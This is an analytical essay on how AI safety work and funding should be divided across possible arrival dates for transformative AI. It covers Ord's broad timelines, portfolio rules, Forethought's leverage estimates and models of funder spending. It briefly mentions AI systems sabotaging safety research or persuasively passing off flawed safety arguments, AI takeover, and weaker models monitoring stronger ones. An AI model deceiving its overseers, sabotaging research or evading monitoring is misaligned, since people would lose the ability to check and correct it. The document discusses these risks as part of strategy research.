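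AI-assisted research might also be less useful than its quantity suggests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes many tasks where it is hard to judge whether the work is right. AI could therefore make a persuasive case that the next system is safe, and neither people nor other AI systems would notice a serious mistake in it. This could happen even if no AI was trying to sabotage the research. Strategy research probably has a larger share of these hard-to-judge tasks. Vaintrob and her co-authors recognise the danger, and one of their priorities is to make sure early systems help researchers instead of burying them in "convincing-seeming slop".

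Unreliable AI research lowers p, the chance that later work makes today's redundant. If someone expects a 90% chance of plentiful AI research in time but thinks a third of it would be wrong in ways nobody noticed, p is 60% for a typical question. About 40% of the value of working on it today would then remain, rather than 10%. But people would get that value only if they used today's research to spot the errors, or at least trusted it when it disagreed with the AI.

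## The view that work should be spread across short and long timelines

Whether to act early, save money or leave questions to later researchers depends heavily on when transformative AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that nobody knows when that will be, so people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and should prepare as a community for both early and late arrivals.

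### Why the distribution should be wide

Well-informed people disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to believe that most of the experts whose estimates fall outside it are wrong, but in a dispute between equals the other side has the better judgement about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

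Many of these experts are also very unsure about their own forecasts. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but in the forecast Ord cites, he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, the single most likely year. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2023 he and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach.

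Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. This implies about a 10% chance of arrival before spring 2029 and another 10% chance of arrival after about 2126.

Disagreement among forecasters is a good reason for a wide distribution of timelines, but it doesn't show where the middle should be. Some of the groups with late forecasts have recently underestimated AI progress, so giving every group equal weight would probably put the average too late.

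The threshold is also vague. Ord gives three examples of what would meet it: AI could take over if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the rate of technological progress. One commenter on Ord's essay found it plausible that AI would become capable of takeover years after the other two changes. Another replied that AI capable of causing those two changes would speed up research so much that the ability to take over would soon follow. Ord accepts that his definition is vague, but prefers it to a precise milestone because he wants to forecast the deadline for solving alignment. Planners can partly avoid the problem by using a different date for each kind of work. For example, unemployment policy has to be ready before mass unemployment, regardless of when alignment must be solved.

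Ord worries that a government minister who hears "we don't know" will pick the most convenient date. He compares the minister to the mayor of a town next to a volcano. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the transcript of a July 2026 interview, he says an eruption within a year would leave time only for an evacuation plan, while ten years would be enough to build earthworks that divert the lava. The town should start on both without waiting for the experts to agree, because they probably won't agree until it is too late to do much.

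### Projects that take five years or more

Ord once thought there wasn't enough time to write another book about the dangers facing humanity. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, the publisher's delays and a year or so for people to read it. But he gives only a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value even if an early arrival would make it worthless.

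This probably understates the loss, because a book's influence continues for years. Ord says he still meets people who work on the biggest risks because they read his earlier book, *The Precipice*. If a book's benefits were spread evenly over years 6 to 15, his distribution implies that about 40% of them would come too late.

The loss also depends on whose timelines one uses. On Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reads it, a book started in January 2027 has about a 54% chance of being too late. To be worth choosing over a project with immediate results, the book would have to be more than twice as valuable, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's own numbers.

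Ord thinks differences of that size are common. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. If a long project would achieve ten times as much as the best short one, it would still achieve five times as much after losing half its value. However, Giving What We Can is a success chosen in hindsight. If only one in ten such projects works, the successful ones have to do ten times as much good as a reliable short project to break even, and more once the chance of AI arriving first is included.

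Ord doesn't think long projects are usually the better choice. AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than it will be later, which he says can matter more than the chance of being too late. A book worth three times as much as a short project is worth 2.4 times as much after the one-fifth loss, and only 1.2 times as much if the value of immediate work is also doubled to account for neglect. Ord guesses that about half of the people whose best option would pay off in five to ten years should switch to something quicker.

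If advanced AI arrives late, different work might also be needed. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if timelines were two years, but could be the most important project of all if they were ten. By 2035 governments may have replaced companies as the leading developers, so a strategy aimed only at companies could be useless. Mass unemployment might make slowing AI down popular with voters, and a treaty that looks impossible now could gain support, but someone would need to have done the diplomatic groundwork by then. A treaty to delay superintelligence might also be easier to agree if there were a credible safer way to build AI, which is one reason Ord values the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's long-term work on an alternative. Ord suggests that somebody list what people would wish they had started if they learned that they had 10 or 15 years.

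### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends *hedging* against an early arrival. He means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. *Betting* on an early arrival means going well beyond this and neglecting the other possibilities. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little, while people already working on AI safety may have started to bet.

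If the aim is to do the most expected good, the main reason to spread work across scenarios is that work on each one has diminishing returns. Investors usually hedge for a different reason, to avoid a large loss even if that lowers their expected return. Ord doesn't have this kind of hedging in mind. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the mistakes he often sees.

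Suppose a community has a fixed amount of work to divide among several arrival dates. Scenario i has probability p<sub>i</sub> and receives x<sub>i</sub> units of work. With logarithmic returns, the good done in that scenario is k<sub>i</sub> × log(x<sub>i</sub>), where k<sub>i</sub> is its leverage relative to the others when they all receive the same amount of work. One more unit of work has an expected value of

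p<sub>i</sub> × k<sub>i</sub> / x<sub>i</sub>

If this is higher in one scenario than in another, moving some work to the first will do more good. At the best split it is therefore the same everywhere, which happens when each scenario's share of the work is proportional to its probability times its leverage:

share of scenario i = p<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>k<sub>2</sub> + …)

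The probabilities that Ord reads from Kokotajlo's forecast give the following shares:

| Arrival | Probability | Share with equal leverage | Share if leverage is doubled in the current term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US presidential term | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Next term | 35% | 35% | 27% |
| The term after that | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | 24% | 19% |

Doubling the current term's leverage raises its weight from 0.28 to 0.56 and the total from 1 to 1.28, so its share of the work becomes 0.56 / 1.28, or about 44%. A share of 80% would require leverage about ten times as high as in the other periods. Anyone who favours such a split should be able to explain why the difference is so large. Neglect can't be part of the explanation, because dividing by x already accounts for it.

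Getting the leverage somewhat wrong does little harm. If leverage is doubled in the current term and the community ignores this, the effect is like losing about 5% of its work. Putting 90% of the work into the current term and dividing the rest in proportion to probability would be like losing nearly half. People who disagree about leverage by a factor of two can therefore follow much the same plan, but a community that concentrates heavily on one period loses far more if it is wrong.

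The rule applies to the total of everyone's work, including work already under way. Suppose the current term should get 44% of the work but already has 60%. One more unit of work would then do almost twice as much good in the later periods, so a new funder should put all of its money there. Ord says it is hard to know how the whole portfolio is divided. Without a rough count of who is preparing for which period, a funder can't tell which scenarios need more work.

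### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on logarithmic returns. If returns are constant, meaning each unit of work adds as much as the one before, all the work should go to the scenario with the highest probability times leverage. If leverage is equal, that is the next presidential term, at 35%. But if leverage in the current term were just over 25% higher, all the work should go there instead. Returns in many cases are probably somewhere between constant and logarithmic. If the good done is proportional to the square root of the work, shares are proportional to the square of probability times leverage, and the current term gets 61% when its leverage is doubled.

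Assuming a fixed amount of work is another simplification, since people will keep working if AI doesn't arrive early. Suppose there is a 28% chance that it arrives in two years and a 72% chance that it arrives in six, with equal leverage and a field of constant size. The early scenario should get 28% of six years' work, or about 1.7 years' worth. That work has to happen in the first two years, so it takes up 84% of the field's time until then. If AI hasn't arrived after two years, everyone can switch to the later scenario.

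That argument for concentrating on early arrival now is strong, but it works only if preparation for a late arrival can wait, and much of the work Ord wants to protect can't. A research field founded in 2029 will be two years behind one founded in 2027, however many people join it. The case for preparing now for a late arrival therefore depends more on how long the preparation takes than on how likely a late arrival is.

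The rule also assumes that each piece of work helps in only one scenario, but many projects help in several. Here are three with invented values:

| Project | Value if AI arrives this term | Value if it arrives later | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 10 | 2 | 4.2 |
| New research field | 0 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Better tests of AI systems | 5 | 6 | 5.7 |

The tests are the best choice overall, even though a different project beats them in each scenario. A community that first divided its budget between periods, and then chose the best project for each, would never fund the tests. It is better to estimate each project's value in every scenario and add up the results.

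Some of those values may be negative. One commenter on Ord's essay thinks Anthropic and other companies use the possibility that advanced AI will arrive early to justify pushing AI forward, which the commenter considers harmful. Another replied that these companies exist to build advanced AI and would do so whatever reasons they gave. If the first commenter is right, some work described as preparation for short timelines makes things worse when timelines are long, and a rule for dividing up useful work doesn't account for that.

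### One person and a whole community

Even if the community should spread its work across timelines, each person should usually specialise. One career adds little to the total work on any scenario, so one person's returns are close to constant. People are also better at some kinds of work than others. Suppose an experienced official can do 10 units of work a year for short timelines or 2 for long ones, while a student can do 1 or 6. If both split their time equally, together they do 5.5 units for short timelines and 4 for long ones. If each specialises, they do 10 and 6.

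Ord recommends spreading work across short and long timelines. As Wiblin summarises it, somebody should be working on each plausible period, but no individual needs to prepare for all of them. People who can achieve something now should keep doing it. Those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to reach a position of influence over ten years, shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

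Specialists are more likely to feel foolish afterwards. Ord would feel that he had wasted years if AI arrived while his next book was at the printer, but he thinks people give this kind of anticipated regret too much weight. He told 80,000 Hours that no textbook on rationality says to make decisions by asking "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" He is right about doing the most good, but people also have their own lives to consider. One commenter on Ord's essay noted that a student who throws away a career to stop dangerous AI can do so only once. That student has a good personal reason to hedge, even if the community would prefer a specialist.

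Specialisation also needs some coordination. If everyone hears the same argument for short timelines and decides separately, they may all choose the same period, leaving nobody to prepare for the others. Funders and career advisers are best placed to correct this because they see many people's plans. Their advice should depend on who is asking and what others are already doing, even if Greenblatt is right that most people should focus on short timelines.

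### Whether the forecasts have changed

Ord published his distribution before most of 2026's AI results, and several other forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for software engineering that a leading company would rather lay off all its human engineers than stop using it. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%.

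The AI Futures Project's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates only slightly earlier. A reader's comment on the group's blog suggests that Kokotajlo had even lowered his chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027, from 25% to 23%. By November, however, the group gave a 35–65% chance that such a system would arrive before 2028.

Ord doesn't appear to have revised his forecast. He gave the same median and interval in the July interview, where he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months but thought it unlikely. According to Wiblin, he gave several reasons why it could take more than a decade. When AI masters one benchmark, nobody knows how many other abilities it lacks. Spending on computing can't keep growing at the same rate. The biggest recent gains have come in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer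 and the AI can learn from many attempts, but learning to run a profitable café in the same way would mean running 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

The interview took place four months before METR reported that Anthropic may be making progress about twice as fast as before. The report covers the pace of progress but not how much remains to be done, so Ord could accept it and still keep a wide distribution. He would find it harder to justify leaving his median unchanged, since faster progress should bring the date forward however much remains.

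The later forecasts change each period's share of the work, but the case for spreading it remains. Suppose the chance of arrival in the current presidential term is now 50%, the middle of the November range, and the chances for the other periods fall in proportion. The term ends a year after the date in that forecast, so 50% may be too low. With doubled leverage, the current term should get 67% of the work instead of 44%. A community that kept the old split would lose the equivalent of about 10% of its work.

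Long projects are affected more. A book started in January 2027 would have roughly a two-thirds chance of being too late, so it would have to be about three times as valuable as work with immediate results. Some books, research fields and institutions may still be valuable enough, but far fewer than under Ord's own numbers.

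## Whether short timelines give more leverage

How much work each period should get depends partly on its leverage, the expected good a unit of work does if AI arrives in that period. People who want to concentrate on short timelines usually say that leverage is higher if AI arrives soon, because few others will have had time to prepare and the danger is greater. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argued in a rough research note from Forethought that this reasoning leaves out part of the calculation.

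They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They don't consider how likely each date is, so readers need to combine the results with a forecast before acting on them.

### Reducing the risk and improving what follows

Let S be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if people do avoid it. V runs from 0, the value of the future after a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is S × V, and there are two ways to raise it:

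- Work that prevents a takeover adds (increase in S) × V
- Work that improves the future without a takeover adds S × (increase in V)

The usual argument for prioritising short timelines compares only the increases in S. Suppose a project would cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point no matter when AI arrived. If V is 0.2 for an early arrival and 0.3 for a later one, the project does 50% more good in the later case, because the future it saves is worth more.

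Taylor and MacAskill therefore tried to estimate V for each date. If AI research is automated by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have done it, and governments will have had little experience with AI. Progress could then be so fast that one company or government gains enough of a lead to dominate the rest. By 2035, institutions will have had years to adapt, and progress after automation will probably be slower. By 2045 it should be slower still, but China will be about as likely as the United States to lead, and Taylor and MacAskill think a Chinese lead is more likely than an American one to leave a handful of people in control.

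To quantify this, Forethought assumes that nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to the best possible one, and that such a future requires four things. No group of fewer than 20 people can end up controlling nearly everything. There must be no other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic. Enough influential people must have values that would lead somewhere very good if they thought them through. Those people must then think them through, without fixing their values too early or being manipulated, and must manage to bargain with people who want something else. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier requirements being met, so multiplying them gives V.

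| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| V, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

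For 2027, the first row of Taylor's estimates gives China a 10% chance of a dominant lead, with about a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows, which adds 5 percentage points of risk. It gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup, which adds about 19 points. By 2045 China accounts for 25 points and the United States for only about 2.5, so the total risk is similar but most of it comes from China rather than the United States.

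Taylor and MacAskill both think 2035 is the best of the three dates. Taylor's V for 2035 is 1.29 times her V for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his. To do as much good as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2027 must therefore cut the risk of takeover by 29% more on Taylor's estimates, or 54% more on MacAskill's. For example, a 1-point cut in the 2035 case would do as much good as a cut of about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

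The gap between 2035 and 2045 is larger, at 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. Using 0.157 would reduce her gap to about 75% but would not change the order of the dates.

### Which guesses matter most

Comparing 2035 with 2027 one row at a time shows where its advantage comes from:

| | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
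| Concentration of power | +5% | +8% |
| Other catastrophes | −1% | −2% |
| Good enough values | +14% | +22% |
| Reflection and bargaining | +10% | +21% |
| All four multiplied | +31% | +56% |

(The totals differ slightly from 29% and 54% because those come from rounded values of V.)

Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but the row for it contributes little. If the last two rows were the same for both dates, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. The full effect of concentration is probably larger than in its own row, because Taylor and MacAskill also consider power held by slightly larger groups, such as 100 people, when they estimate the chance of good values.

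The last two rows are also the least certain. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection. In Taylor's estimates, 2035 would lose its advantage if she raised her 2027 figures from 57% to 65% and from 50% to 57%, and a person could easily change their mind by that much in a week.

Taylor and MacAskill likewise warn that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily make 2027 the date with the highest V. They initially expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, because short ones look so chaotic, but became less sure once they considered China's growing influence. They consider the formula more important than the numbers they put into it.

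Taylor and MacAskill's agreement about the order of the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because their reasons differ. Taylor rates 2045 as worse than 2035 mainly because people are more likely to fail at reflection or bargaining. MacAskill's figure for that kind of failure barely changes, and his estimate drops mostly because of worse values. The two sets of estimates also aren't independent, since MacAskill credits one of his arguments to Taylor.

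How much more a person can reduce the risk of takeover on short timelines is probably the most influential input, but the note doesn't estimate it. V changes the comparison by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. In Cotton-Barratt's 2015 survey, estimates of how much more total work could be done if AI arrived later ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and under logarithmic returns that ratio applies directly to risk reduction. So someone could accept Forethought's estimates of V and still think short timelines have several times the leverage.

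### Why the advice depends on the kind of work

Forethought gives different advice to people who work directly on preventing takeover, people who fund that work, and people who try to improve futures in which no takeover happens.

Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on shorter timelines. They can't save this year's work for 2035, when the field will be larger and governments and other institutions may have reduced much of the risk. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that these people can cut the risk by at least 50% more on 2027 timelines, which would make up for the lower V.

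Money, by contrast, can grow before it is spent. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would become two to six times as large between 2027 and 2035. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the EA Forum version of the note, gives the underlying figures, including growth of 24% a year in committed money after subtracting $16.5 billion attributed to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in 2022, so any calculation of future growth also has to allow for losses.

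Funders also face limits on how quickly they can spend well. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. If progress is slower after AI research is automated, funders may have a long period in which they can pay for human-level AI researchers that people can keep under control. They could then add as many equally skilled researchers as they could afford, without having to recruit them. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders focus on timelines closer to 2035.

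People who want to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over should tentatively focus on longer timelines, such as 2045. Their work is worth S × (increase in V), where S is the chance of avoiding a takeover and V is the value of the future if we do. S is probably higher if AI arrives late, because more people will have worked on safety and slower progress would make it easier to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. The main reason for doubt is that today's models may be unusually safe, because they learn from human writing and so understand human values well, and a later kind of AI might lack this advantage.

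This argument for long timelines is limited because S can't go above 100%. If the chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 case is 80%, a later arrival can make this kind of work at most 25% more valuable. If the chance is 40%, it could make the work up to two and a half times as valuable. The argument is therefore strong only for people who think an early arrival would be very dangerous.

A loss of influence could easily cancel an advantage of 25%. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading AI companies, so those companies might consider an unusual concern such as the welfare of AI systems. A government project would probably be harder to influence, and a Chinese one harder still. Forethought is unsure whether the possible increase in V is larger or smaller on longer timelines.

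The choice between kinds of work may matter more than the choice between dates. If S is 80%, raising V by one percentage point is worth about 12 times as much as raising S by one point on MacAskill's estimate of V for 2035, and about three times as much on Taylor's. These figures don't measure how hard it is to raise V by a point, but they explain why someone with MacAskill's views might care less about takeover, and so less about short timelines.

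### Considerations that change with the level of risk

Delaney, who commented on a draft of Forethought's note, has listed considerations on both sides. Several are familiar, such as neglect and the difficulty of predicting what AI will look like in the distant future. Two others are based on the level of risk but support opposite conclusions.

The first consideration is that if the overall risk is low, most of it may lie in unusually early arrivals. Suppose an early arrival has a 30% chance of happening and would carry a 40% risk of takeover, while a late one has a 70% chance of happening and would carry a 5% risk. Early arrivals would then account for 77% of the total risk. The second consideration applies if the overall risk is very high. People may already have almost no chance of preventing takeover in the early cases, so they should prepare for the late ones, where they might succeed.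 Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a term from card games for planning around the few cards that could still save you.

These arguments are compatible. If a piece of work again raises the odds of a good outcome by a tenth, the gains are:

| | Chance of a good outcome | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Low overall risk, early arrival | 60% | 2.3 |
| Low overall risk, late arrival | 95% | 0.4 |
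| High overall risk, early arrival | 1% | 0.1 |
| High overall risk, late arrival | 30% | 2.0 |

An optimist gets about five times as much from work on the early case as from work on the late one, while a pessimist gets about twenty times as much from work on the late case. These differences are far larger than those between Forethought's estimates of V. Two people who agree about timelines and neglect can therefore still disagree about leverage because one is much more worried.

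Some of Delaney's other reasons for favouring longer timelines apply only to certain people or certain dates. One is that junior people will have more influence later in their careers. But if a student's yearly output quadruples by 2035 while the field becomes five times as large, her share of the work still falls slightly. Another is that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to listen to advocates of AI safety rules. That favours preparing for the years after January 2029, but it doesn't favour 2045 over 2032.

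Delaney finds the reasons for prioritising short timelines a bit stronger and tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is early 2029 in Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reads it, and roughly the mid-2040s for the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so the rule leaves most of the disagreement about dates unresolved.

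Delaney calls the rule very simplistic. One reader suggested scoring each intervention against each timeline, as in the earlier comparison of an emergency plan, a new research field and better tests.

### When the important decisions get made

Forethought's three dates all refer to something AI can do. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on the blog of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), proposes asking instead when people will make the most important decisions. Some of those decisions may come well before AI can automate AI research, and others, such as how to use AI's new abilities, may come years after.

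The essay illustrates this with the views of Greenblatt, who thinks there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by early 2031. Yet in a conversation with the essay's author, he endorsed something like 15% of "decision importance" falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. These numbers are second-hand and come from one conversation, but they are an example of how someone with short timelines can still expect most of the important decisions to come later.

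The essay applies the idea to someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, and make no difference after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the job gives her seven years of work, and the degree gives her five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also equivalent to seven.

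The two options are otherwise tied, but the degree is slightly better once we account for decision importance. If she takes the job, she is present for all 60 points of importance up to 2036. If she does the degree, she misses the first 15 points but is 40% more effective for the other 45, which is equivalent to 63 points.

The author then adjusts for leverage, multiplying decision importance by 3 before 2029 and by one third after 2036:

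| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The job is now worth 15 × 3 + 25 + 20, or 90, while the degree is still worth 63. The degree would have to double her effectiveness to match the job.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 3. The job is better if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as high as in 2029–2036. If the benefit of the degree lasted beyond 2036, with that period still counting for a third, the threshold would rise to about 1.6. The author adapted the leverage figures from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be totally wrong. Even so, on these assumptions the job is better if early leverage is at least twice as high.

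A more basic problem with the adjustment is that the reasons for higher leverage (neglect and predictability) apply to scenarios in which AI arrives early, whereas decision importance refers to when people make the decisions. A law passed in 2028 might matter mostly because of AI that arrives in 2035, and preparation for 2035 isn't especially neglected just because some decisions about it come early. Multiplying the importance of all decisions before 2029 by 3 therefore probably overstates the case for the job.

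A funder also should not use the adjusted shares as targets for dividing the whole field's work. The portfolio rule already accounts for neglect, so using these shares would count it twice.

The essay's multiplier of 3 reflects neglect and tractability but not V, so we can combine it with Forethought's estimates. Dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves about 2.3 or 1.9. If both sets of guesses are roughly right, work to prevent takeover has about twice as much leverage on the shortest timelines as on those around 2035. But someone who thinks arrival around 2035 is three times as likely should still prepare for 2035.

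The master's degree also does better than some other long-term plans. The essay points out that the degree's benefits will last if AI arrives late, while research aimed at a late arrival also suffers from nearsightedness.

### What would narrow the disagreement

More people could fill in Forethought's table, and the same people could do it again a month later. If 2035 usually kept its advantage, that result would deserve more weight than it does now, when it rests on two sets of guesses. If the advantage often reversed, planners could treat V as equal across the dates and concentrate on risk reduction. The exercise would take each person a few hours.

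For risk reduction, the most useful measurement is how fast everyone else's effort is growing. Under logarithmic returns, the total work ever done on a problem has to grow by about 3% a year between 2027 and 2035 to cancel Taylor's advantage for 2035, or by a little under 6% to cancel MacAskill's. Actual growth seems to be much faster. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical work. Technical staff numbers have grown by about 21% a year and non-technical numbers by about 30%. If total work grew at those rates, it would be about five to eight times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

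Those growth rates are rough because the author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. That assumption makes the field look too large in earlier years, so the rates probably understate growth. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years keep rising in later counts, and suggested that the current count may also be 50–100% too low. A constant undercount wouldn't affect the growth rate, but a shift of work from specialised organisations to universities and ordinary companies would.

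Fast growth in the field favours prioritising short timelines only to the extent that today's work doesn't cause that growth. Asking new staff how they entered the field, and what they would otherwise be doing, would give at least a rough idea of how much growth current work causes.

For funders, the main unknown is how much money short projects can use. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that Coefficient Giving expects to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funding partner in 2026. As its staff's timelines have shortened, they have spent more time looking for people to fill gaps where they receive no good applications. This search takes far more staff time per dollar than its other approaches, which supports Forethought's view that people are scarcer than money on short timelines.

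Much more money may be coming. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and much of the money may go to other causes. But a tenth of the $112 billion would pay for about eleven years of AI grants at Coefficient Giving's 2026 rate. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, less than a year before Forethought's earliest scenario ends.

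Grant-makers could measure this limit by tracking the quality of their grants as they hire more staff. They would need to assess projects that produce results within a year separately from slower ones. If the second billion dollars spent on one-year projects did nearly as much good as the first, funders would have much less reason to concentrate on 2035.

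## How fast funders should spend

Once a funder has chosen which arrival dates to prepare for, it still has to decide how much to spend each year. Saved money grows, but any left when transformative AI arrives may be worth little. Spending buys research and influence, with diminishing returns. Mathematicians treat this as an *optimal control* problem, in which the funder chooses a spending rate for every moment and each choice changes how much is left for later.

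### When leftover money is still useful

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, built a simple model of how fast to spend. One funder holds all the money and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The funder doesn't know how long AGI will take to arrive or how much research will make it safe, and either could be ten times the median estimate. Everyone dies if the funder hasn't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise, humanity survives and the funder spends the remaining money on other good things.

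| Median time until AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | Up to about 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In general, the funder should save everything while AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, spend about 3% a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades, and cut back if that date passes without AGI.

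These rates are so low partly because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier draft Dickens gave it none, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share of the money each decade, sometimes all of it. The 3% figure is therefore advice for a donor who also cares about other causes. In the model, money can also buy any amount of research instantly, which makes waiting look better than it is.

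Models of when to spend can produce extreme plans when growth is fast. When a reader asked about staff instead of money, Dickens modelled a field that has 1% of the labour it needs and grows by 20% a year through recruitment, with AGI expected around 2050. The best plan in the model was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, even though this left a 50% chance that AGI would arrive before anyone had done any research.

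### Money, research and influence

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* presented a much more detailed model of how a single funder could maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The model assigns no value to leftover money.

The funder has three stocks: money M (in millions of dollars), research R and influence I. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. If the funder spends x a year on research and y on influence, then with Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks change each year by

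- money: rM − x − y
- research: x<sup>0.3</sup> − 0.03R
- influence: c × y<sup>0.2</sup> × I<sup>0.3</sup> − 0.25I

Savings grow at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses about 25% a year, since the company that listens today may not be the one that builds AGI. Having some influence makes it easier to gain more, but competition makes influence more expensive. The factor c is the influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to eventually fall to 0.02.

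The small exponents are a strong reason to spend steadily. Suppose a funder can either spend $100 million on research this year and the same next year, or save the first $100 million at a 20% return and spend $220 million next year. The $220 million would buy only 1.27 times as much research as $100 million does, while spending in both years would buy twice as much.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and preparedness S determines the chance of success Q:

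- S = (γR<sup>0.3</sup> + (1 − γ)I<sup>0.3</sup>)<sup>1/0.3</sup>
- Q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−l(S − S₀)</sup>)

Here γ is the weight on research. More of one stock can partly make up for a lack of the other. The second formula gives an S-shaped curve: the chance of success rises slowly at first, fastest around S₀, where it is 50%, and slowly again near 100%. A larger l makes the curve steeper. (The appendix misprints two of these formulas, leaving out the division in Q and giving the wrong sign for the loss of influence.)

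The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it maximises the chance of success averaged over its timelines p(t):

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e<sup>−0.02t</sup> dt

The last factor is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for the chance that another catastrophe makes the work pointless. Leaving that discount aside, suppose AGI will arrive either early or late. Spending slowly gives a 15% chance of success if AGI arrives early and 40% if it arrives late, while spending quickly gives 20% and 36%. If early and late arrival are equally likely, spending quickly is slightly better, with a 28% chance of success against 27.5%. If early arrival has only a 30% chance, spending slowly is better, at 32.5% against 31.2%.

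Under the best spending schedule, one more dollar does the same good whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence, or saves it. Cook and Corlouer search for this schedule numerically, and warn that their program sometimes returns a worse one.

### What the model implied in 2022

Cook and Corlouer tried three timelines and three levels of difficulty. These are the average shares of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

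| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
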